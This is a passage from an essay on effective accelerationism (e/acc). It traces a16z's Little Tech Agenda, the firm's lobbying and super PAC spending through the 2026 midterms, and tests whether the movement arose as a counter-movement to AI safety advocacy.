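In *The Little Tech Agenda* (5 July 2024), Andreessen and Horowitz gave start-ups a political name, "Little Tech", and called bad government policy the greatest threat to them. They wrote that they would support politicians who favoured start-ups, oppose those who did not, and work with the undecided, regardless of party.

Andreessen and Horowitz accuse the government of using investigations and threats to hobble crypto and of preparing to do the same to AI. They also complain that officials pressed banks to drop certain start-ups, bought from established defence companies, and stopped large technology companies from acquiring small ones. Finally, they object to a proposed tax on unrealized gains, which they say would "absolutely kill" start-ups and the venture capital industry. Under such a tax, an investor whose shares rose from $10 million to $100 million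 could owe money on the $90 million gain before selling any of them. Biden had proposed it only for households worth more than $100 million.

The complaint about acquisitions fits badly with the title. When Google buys a start-up, the start-up's investors make money and Google grows, so a rule against such purchases limits Big Tech but also hurts venture capitalists. The two men were also willing to work with Big Tech when it suited them. In November 2024 they and the heads of Microsoft issued a joint policy statement saying that large and small companies could cooperate. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* called Microsoft's support for open-source AI surprising, given its close relationship with OpenAI.

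Eleven days after publishing the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. Fortune (2024) reported that they warned Biden's officials could crush start-ups and turn America into a declining power like Germany or a former one like Argentina. They also told employees they planned to donate to groups supporting Trump.

Andreessen later said that Biden's officials told him in a meeting that spring that the government would let only a few large companies build advanced AI and that he should not bother funding start-ups. If his account is accurate, the meeting gave him a much stronger reason to switch parties than anything in the executive order. But the list of complaints in the agenda, which he published soon after the meeting, has only one line about AI.

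In October, after Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told employees that he and his wife would donate to groups backing her. He had known her for years. He also said the firm's view of Biden's policies had not changed.

### How the argument changed

None of these political texts mentions entropy, the will of the universe or machines that replace people. The ideas that appear instead are not the same in every text.

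| Text | Foreign rivals | Start-ups | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz's statement, December 2023 | American leadership, with no country named | Need a voice against Big Tech | Not mentioned |
| Alliance manifesto, 2024 | Unnamed "adversaries" | Need protection from licences | A section of its own |
| Little Tech Agenda, July 2024 | "A hostile China" | The main subject | Not mentioned |

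Post-humanism disappeared as the movement turned to lobbying because members of Congress answer to voters who expect to remain human. The physics was useless because a senator could accept every equation in the founding notes and still not know how to vote on a reporting threshold. A warning that the rule would bankrupt companies in her state would give her a reason to vote against it.

The replacement arguments came from Andreessen and the technology industry rather than from e/acc's founders. Andreessen had already combined China, start-ups and open source in his June 2023 essay, and technology companies had been warning Congress about foreign competitors for decades. The lobbyists mostly promoted Andreessen's programme in Washington, which lacked e/acc's thermodynamic arguments because he had never used them.

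Supporting open source also conflicts with competing against China, since anyone who publishes a model's weights gives them to Chinese companies too. a16z later responded in *Asserting American leadership in open source AI* that 80% of developers building with open-source tools were using Chinese ones, and that whoever supplies such tools can influence how AI develops. On this view, American companies lose more by leaving the world to build on Chinese models than by letting China copy theirs. The argument is reasonable for ordinary models but weaker for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a second supplier adds to the danger.

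### Allies in government

Technology leaders quickly made peace with Trump after he won in November 2024. Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping with the transition. Altman, Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to the inauguration. Meta and Amazon were the kind of company the Little Tech Agenda had attacked, and they had their own reasons to want a new president's goodwill, so their gifts are weak evidence of e/acc's influence.

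Several people from Andreessen's circle joined the administration. Sriram Krishnan, an a16z partner, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He and his wife hosted a podcast, where he had interviewed Andreessen about the June essay. Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, took over the federal personnel office. Jim O'Neill, one of the technology figures drawn to e/acc in 2023, became deputy secretary of health. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became adviser on AI and crypto. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) traces Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley to investors with podcasts, including Sacks.

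Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as e/acc supporters had wanted. He had promised to do so at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, and his party put the promise in its platform a week before the endorsement. The endorsement therefore cannot have caused his position on AI, although that position may be why they chose him.

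The case for influence is stronger with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged developers to release open models. Krishnan worked on the plan, and a16z had asked for something similar in its formal comments. But the firm was one of more than 10,000 commenters, and Meta wanted the same thing. Six months before the plan, the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a strong open model, which gave officials their own urgent reason to want American ones.

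At a summit that a16z organized in March 2025, Vice President JD Vance discussed the tension between "techno-optimists" and populists in Trump's coalition and said he belonged to both groups. The speech is rare direct evidence about the spread of ideas, because it shows the vice president using Andreessen's label, though he used it to talk about factories and wages.

The allies also lost some fights, which suggests that a16z was not directing policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, although Sacks had supported the ban. The Little Tech Agenda had called for more high-skilled immigration, but that September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main visa that technology companies use. Andreessen and Horowitz had also praised the government's long-term investment in science, but the administration cut research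 grants to universities.

Others, including OpenAI, were pushing in the same direction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. OpenAI had far more at stake than any e/acc account, and a government that wanted to help AI companies could have learned what those companies wanted from OpenAI alone.

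By spring 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, judged that the accelerationists had neither won nor lost in domestic politics. By "accelerationists" he means the industry's political wing and its allies, few of whom would have read the notes of 2022. In *Failing the Future*, he writes that they had not secured a moratorium on state laws, but that there was no substantive federal regulation either. He thinks this was a poor result for a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress. An e/acc supporter could answer that the absence of regulation was the whole aim. Leicht argues that delay only lets anger build, and that when Congress does act, it will use proposals the accelerationists had no part in writing.

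Sacks had left his post by April 2026 and started his own AI super PAC. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Hackers used AI in a series of attacks that summer, and there were signs that the federal government might restrict open models. In July a16z signed another letter defending them, this time under a Republican president. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also signed, according to Techmeme's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, and others sign a letter defending open-source AI*. During the autumn campaign, Trump still insisted that America make beating China in AI its first priority.

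### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC network, Leading the Future. Its goal was a single, light set of federal rules instead of differing state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. One arm, Think Big, supported Democrats, and another, American Mission, supported Republicans. A non-profit that did not have to disclose its donors also ran advertisements.

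Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had been Fairshake's spokesman, ran Leading the Future. Working there did not require knowing what e/acc meant. The network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

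Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful models. Bores was running for Congress and was well behind in a crowded field when the attacks began. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attacks helped him by making him better known. Shortly after the first advertisements, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of his law, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. By then, Think Big had reported spending $118,350 against him. Hochul later signed a softened law, but companies had been lobbying her directly for months, so the timing alone does not show that the advertisements influenced her.

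Bores lost his primary in June 2026. By then, safety advocates had built their own network, Public First, which received about half its money from Anthropic. The figures below, apart from the donors, come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
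| Main named donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The victory over Bores also hurt the super PAC. Brockman's employees at OpenAI objected so strongly that he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Leicht had predicted some of this harm before the vote. Fairshake frightened Congress because its targets lost and nobody could offer another explanation for their defeats. If a safety advocate can raise millions from the other side as soon as the industry attacks him, the attack looks less frightening, whoever wins.

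Most of Leading the Future's 41 winners were running in safe seats, so the number of wins doesn't show what its money achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 50% chance. They would win 42 seats on average (38 + 4) even if the network spent nothing.

The competitive races are more informative. In South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024, American Mission and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated. *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News) reports that American Mission's candidates also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

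White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of them, with $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. Her count is better evidence about crypto than about AI, because the crypto committee Fairshake alone spent $166 million in the election. One of Fairshake's defeats was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won election back to the Senate.

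*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole cycle, mainly to Republicans. Their $25 million for Leading the Future in 2025 was a little over a fifth of that, so AI policy may not have been their main reason for giving even then.

Voters had plenty of other reasons to punish Republicans. A Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, put the war with Iran and its effects at home first. But voters no longer ignored AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported exit polls in which two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where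 it needed to. That argument had replaced the earlier one about thermodynamics, and it had persuaded officials much more than the public.

Some winning candidates disagreed with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported the state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

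The network can tolerate some disloyalty. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a new law with only 41 senators, while passing it takes 60 senators, a majority of the House and usually the president's support. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

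## Whether the movement formed in reaction to AI safety advocacy

There are at least five explanations of where e/acc came from, and they predict different things. By 2026, investors who had applauded e/acc and people who wanted to slow AI were spending tens of millions of dollars against each other in elections, but that doesn't show that the movement began in 2022 as opposition to AI safety advocacy.

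The most obvious explanation is that AI safety advocates provoked the movement. If so, its founders should have been arguing with them before it was named, and it should have grown when they gained influence. If e/acc instead continued the Extropians' libertarian techno-optimism, its doctrine should be mostly unchanged when every mention of AI risk is removed. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, gives most weight to the wider public turn against the technology industry, which would bring in followers who have nothing to do with AI. Molly White suspects commercial interest, in which case people with money in AI should be the most eager supporters. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru see a dispute between people with closely related ideas, who should agree about nearly everything except the danger of AI.

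All five could be partly true, since one person can hold an old belief, dislike a new opponent and own shares in an AI company. They may also apply to different years, since two people talking on Twitter in 2022 may have had different reasons from the donors of 2025.

### A test from the study of social movements

In 1996 the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg proposed that counter-movements arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and political allies are available to help the opposition organize. Simin Fadaee summarizes these conditions in a chapter of *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014). The usual example is the campaign against abortion, which grew as the abortion-rights movement became more popular.

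Opposition is likely when the three conditions hold, but they don't show why any particular opponent objects. An investor could experience all three and still be acting on beliefs he had held for twenty years. The test is therefore more informative when a condition is missing.

Scholars also disagree about what a counter-movement is. Some apply the word to any movement that resists a social change, while Fadaee applies it only to a movement that opposes another movement. She defines a movement as more organized than a crowd but less organized than a formal organization. E/acc barely met that definition in its first months. AI safety advocacy in 2022 was also an unusual movement, since most of its few hundred people did technical research.

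Research on climate politics offers a way to separate reaction from commercial interest as causes of a counter-movement. In *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, Furuta and Bromley (2025) tracked where organizations opposed to climate action appeared in more than 160 countries between 1990 and 2018. These organizations were more likely to appear in countries whose governments had done more to protect the environment, but no more likely in countries with more oil revenue, higher emissions per person or more industry. Furuta and Bromley think government action matters so much because it makes an issue widely known, imposes costs and gives opponents something specific to attack.

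National averages can hide the interests of particular companies, and an oil firm in Texas could fund a think tank in Stockholm. But if Furuta and Bromley are right, and AI is anything like climate change, e/acc started too early and in the wrong place to be a reaction to regulation. The United States had no federal law aimed at advanced AI in May 2022, whereas the European Commission had proposed its AI Act more than a year before. E/acc began in the American technology industry, where its founders could meet effective altruists socially, and whatever they were reacting to in 2022 was more immediate to them than legislation.

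### What the founders remembered

When someone in the March 2023 Space asked how e/acc started, Jezos began with the nihilism he had fallen into as a physicist. He said people cite "heat death", a uniform state of the universe in which nothing more can happen, as a reason to think nothing matters. Learning how life and intelligence arose had ended his nihilism.

He then described meeting bayeslord and a few others. According to diyhpl.us, he said they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", as well as the "hallmonitor complex", his term for people who want to control how others live. EA was popular, so they decided to "troll them a bit" with the name.

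This is the most direct testimony that e/acc was a reaction, and the name supports it, because the joke in "effective" depends on knowing about effective altruism (EA). The name is also better evidence than a memory, since it dates from May 2022 and nobody could change it afterwards. It shows that the founders were mocking EA, but not how much they were concerned with AI safety as opposed to EA in general, or to anyone who polices other people's behavior.

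Jezos gave other motives in the same conversation. He called the lack of progress in theoretical physics since the 1970s heartbreaking, and thought physicists would need much better technology to get any further. He also wanted to cheer up despairing friends, a motive partly connected to AI safety advocacy because he blamed LessWrong and Yudkowsky for their mood. His own nihilism had a different source, the prospect of the heat death of the universe.

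In the same Space, Andreessen complained that society had stagnated for fifty years. He had no part in founding e/acc, so his complaint explains why the movement appealed to him, not why it formed. That makes it weaker evidence than it seems against the view that e/acc formed in reaction to AI safety advocacy.

Founders' memories can also change to suit the moment. Jezos and bayeslord were speaking about nine months after they named the movement, to a friendly audience that included a billionaire. FTX had collapsed in the meantime, so anyone who had distrusted effective altruists early now looked perceptive. A story about escaping despair is also flattering. Admitting to trolling is less dignified, which would normally make the admission more believable, but to that audience it may have been a boast.

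### Bostrom's urn

bayeslord's account of his motives was more specific. He said that he and Jezos had discussed Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) "last January". He almost certainly meant January 2022, because he went on to describe Bankman-Fried as someone gaining power, and by January 2023 Bankman-Fried was facing trial. bayeslord had taken the paper seriously when it came out, and the pandemic made its vision of government seem more realistic to him. Then people like Bankman-Fried began to push politics in what looked like the same direction.

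Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white or grey, for inventions that were good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In his best-known thought experiment, physicists find an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with an electric current, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments have limited the spread of real nuclear weapons partly because the materials are scarce, and they could not have restricted access to glass in the same way.

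He hypothesizes that if invention continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some want to cause destruction.

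Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in ten million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and a police force that stopped 99% would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software and officials monitor the feeds for forbidden work. He considers stronger global government for a different kind of black ball, such as a weapon that would give an advantage to whichever state struck first.

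bayeslord told the Space that all this was Bostrom's "recommendation", though he admitted he was "super paraphrasing". As a summary that is unfair. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false, and he warns that the same powers could support a tyranny. But he also discusses building the means of surveillance before anyone needs them, which gives bayeslord's worry some basis.

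bayeslord's larger leap was from the paper to the donors. He offered no evidence that Bankman-Fried wanted a world government. The Oregon candidate whom effective altruists backed, and who lost his primary two weeks before the first e/acc post, campaigned largely on preventing pandemics. The paper is not mainly about AI either. If it helped inspire e/acc, the founders were reacting to a prospect of central control in which AI safety was one element, and lockdowns had made that prospect vivid. Jezos, too, brought up the pandemic in the Space, where he contrasted China's single national policy with the American states' freedom to try different ones.

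### Counting what the texts attack

Texts from the period are a check on these memories. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, consists of 36 short points, not counting the introduction, headings, footnotes and closing summary.

| What a point has to do to count | Points | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Name effective altruists or AI safety advocates | 1 | 3% |
| The above, or appear under the heading that answers "AGI alarmists" | 8 | 22% |
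| Either of the above, or criticize slowing technology or controlling society from above | 17 | 47% |

The single point in the first row mentions "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. Jezos and bayeslord explained "EA" in a footnote, so they seem to have expected readers who had never heard of their opponents.

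The count gives long and short points equal weight, and another reader might classify a few of them differently. Still, under any of these rules, more than half of the notes would make sense to someone who knew nothing about AI safety. The seven points that answer the alarmists are also strange answers, since four object to people's attachment to the human form and none addresses the alarmists' main argument, that a powerful system might pursue a goal its makers never intended.

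The notes support part of bayeslord's testimony, because one point criticizes a "CCP-style panopticon", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He and Jezos wrote that four months before FTX collapsed, when they had no reason yet to claim foresight. They did not name Bostrom or Bankman-Fried.

Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 gives twelve names to what it calls a "mass demoralization campaign". Only one of them, existential risk, belongs mainly to AI safety advocates and their allies. A generous count would be five, because people also apply the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management to AI. The rest concern the environment, economic growth and how companies should behave. The list is only a small part of the manifesto, and most of the surrounding text argues for growth, markets and energy. In his June essay, which is mostly a reply to fears about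 AI, Andreessen wrote as an opponent of AI safety advocacy, but in the manifesto he opposed half a century of caution more generally.

### The family quarrel

Gebru and Torres coined TESCREAL from the initials of seven outlooks: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig, Torres treats e/acc as a variant of this bundle and calls its fight with the longtermists a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms.

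Torres has good evidence for the resemblance. MacAskill hopes future civilization will be very large, provided its people live well, and worries that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction. Verdon wrote that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth". Both camps want civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they can use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon said that "effective" meant finding the actions with the "highest impact" on the growth of civilization, which is close to how effective altruists describe their aim. In a 2023 interview he said that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

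The founders also exaggerated at least one difference. They wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, had no particular allegiance to the biological body. Torres replies that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either, and quotes Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, who thinks preserving humanity exactly as it is might squander its potential.

Torres's map is right to put e/acc and longtermism close together if it measures beliefs about the year one million. But if it measured views on whether governments should restrict AI companies now, which is the question legislators have to vote on, longtermists would be closer to Gebru, who also wants regulation, than to e/acc, which would be at the far edge.

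Resemblance does not rule out reaction either. Fadaee, in Derichs and Fennert, notes that opposing movements often come to use similar language and present their goals in similar ways, so some resemblance would exist whichever explanation was true. Jezos says he already had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" when he worked in physics, before he met the others, which favours Torres's family explanation. That explanation accounts well for Jezos but less well for a follower like Doricko, who seeds clouds for a living. It also does not explain why the quarrel broke out in 2022, when people from the related movements had been on the same mailing lists thirty years before.

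### Followers outside AI

Asparouhova bases her explanation on people like Doricko. She writes that the AI safety debate does not explain why e/acc became popular among technologists who had nothing to do with AI. She thinks they were responding to a broader public fear of the technology industry, which by then had spread into the industry itself.

Asparouhova draws on Carlota Perez, whose 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes a pattern running from steam power to digital communication. Technologists promote a breakthrough for decades, investors rush in, a bubble bursts, and only then does society work out how to live with the technology. Programmers followed this pattern when they fought American export controls on encryption, which the law then treated as a munition. With AI, some of the builders asked for restraint almost at once. Asparouhova finds this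 anomalous and says effective accelerationists were disheartened to see their peers so timid.

This is partly a theory of reaction to AI safety, since the timid peers were often people who had signed letters about AI. The broader part of the theory has trouble explaining the timing, because the public turned on the industry around 2016 and people who wanted to defend invention already had progress studies from 2019. Such an old grievance can explain why so many engineers were ready to agree with e/acc when they came across it, and bayeslord similarly described existing beliefs that lacked a label. But the grievance does not explain who created the label or why they modelled it on effective altruism.

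The older libertarian techno-optimism supplied most of the doctrine, but it had been around since the 1980s, so it also cannot by itself explain a change in 2022.

### Four stages

The three conditions give different results at different points in the movement's life.

| Stage | Were safety advocates succeeding? | Whose interests did they threaten? | Who could help the opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
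| Founding, May to July 2022 | In money and recruits, not in law | Nobody's directly | Nobody powerful |
| Growth, late 2022 to late 2023 | Increasingly, from March 2023 | AI developers, above all those publishing open models | Investors |
| Investors' adoption, 2023 | Not much in March, clearly by June | Owners of AI start-ups | Some sympathetic politicians |
| Political organization, from November 2023 | Yes, with an executive order and state bills | The same owners, and large AI companies | Trump and much of his party |

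Only the first of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions for a counter-movement held at the founding in 2022, and only in part. As far as anyone knows, neither Jezos nor bayeslord had lost a job or a customer because of anything AI safety advocates had achieved by then. Meyer and Staggenborg's account makes a counter-movement unlikely in those circumstances, and the one that appeared was tiny. The founding was partly a reaction, as much to effective altruists' wealth and manner as to anything they had done about AI. That reaction gave the movement a name, a joke and a set of opponents. Its ideas about physics and its faith in markets came from elsewhere, and Jezos would probably have kept posting about them under another label.

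The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) came six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the pause letter, but most of the movement's growth came after both. That growth could reflect a reaction to safety advocacy, but ChatGPT also made AI exciting, and people may have joined out of enthusiasm without thinking about AI's critics. The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 comes close to separating the two causes. OpenAI released no new model that weekend, but many people believed that directors worried about AI had seized control of the leading AI company, and e/acc won more attention than ever before.

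That belief was mostly wrong, according to the people involved, but a mistaken belief can still prompt a counter-movement. The sociologist Nancy Whittier, whom Fadaee quotes, calls the origins of counter-movements "largely interpretive" because opponents respond to what they think the other side has won. Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition lasts longer if it can present the conflict as one over the values of a whole society. Jezos did this when he said the old culture war between left and right had given way to one in which "degrowth is death". The movement grew largely in reaction to AI safety advocacy, though nobody can say how large it would have become on ChatGPT's popularity alone.

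**Investors' adoption.** Andreessen joined the founders' Space in early March 2023, weeks before the pause letter, and mostly repeated his old complaint about stagnation. By June safety advocates had achieved far more, and he wrote several thousand words against people who feared AI. An older belief brought him to e/acc, and the success of safety advocates led him to campaign. His firm's investments gave him another reason. Reaction to safety advocacy explains when and how forcefully investors campaigned better than it explains what they believed.

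The evidence that the movement formed in reaction to AI safety advocacy is strongest for its political organization, where all three conditions held by the end of 2023. Furuta and Bromley would expect government action like Biden's order to provoke opposition, and a16z responded to the order within four days. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act each drew a separate opposition campaign. By December 2023, Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, which gave the opposition a powerful ally. The opposition meets all of the definitions of a counter-movement, if an alliance run mainly by investors and their consultants counts as a movement. It also had many concerns besides AI, chiefly cryptocurrency.

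The change of personnel probably made the opposition last longer. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during fights over policy and after events that drew public attention, but gun rights groups had steadier income and kept growing for longer. E/acc's accounts had no steady income and depended on attention, which rose briefly with the OpenAI crisis and the Forbes report. Andreessen and Horowitz could pay staff even when attention was low.

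### Whether e/acc changed its opponents

Opposing movements also shape each other. The sociologists Mayer Zald and Bert Useem, in another passage Fadaee quotes, described the relation as "a sometimes loosely coupled tango of mobilization and demobilization". If e/acc was a countermovement in this sense, safety advocates should have changed their behavior in response to it.

There is little evidence that AI safety advocates were reacting to e/acc in 2023. The best evidence is Grimes's warning, quoted in The New Atlantis, that e/acc was pushing people at non-profits to call for regulation. She knew people on both sides, so her impression has some value, but she did not name an organization that had changed its plans. The main campaigns of that spring have simpler causes. The pause letter appeared shortly after GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety had its large grant before many people outside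 Twitter had heard of e/acc.

E/acc had a clearer effect on people who were worried about AI but did not want to campaign against it. Buterin's d/acc and Entrepreneur First's programme gave some of them a way to respond to the danger by founding a company.

The biggest change came through elections, after Leading the Future began raising money in 2025. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) uses Senate race results to argue that opposing voters mobilize when organizations persuade them that a movement's victory would threaten their interests. Leading the Future made that easy for safety advocates by announcing whom it meant to defeat, which allowed Public First to present Alex Bores as the man the AI industry wanted to destroy.

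In 2022, before e/acc existed, effective altruists backed a candidate in Oregon who shared their ideas. Few voters knew or cared who opposed him. Four years later, safety advocates put $15 million behind a legislator whom their opponents had already singled out as a target.
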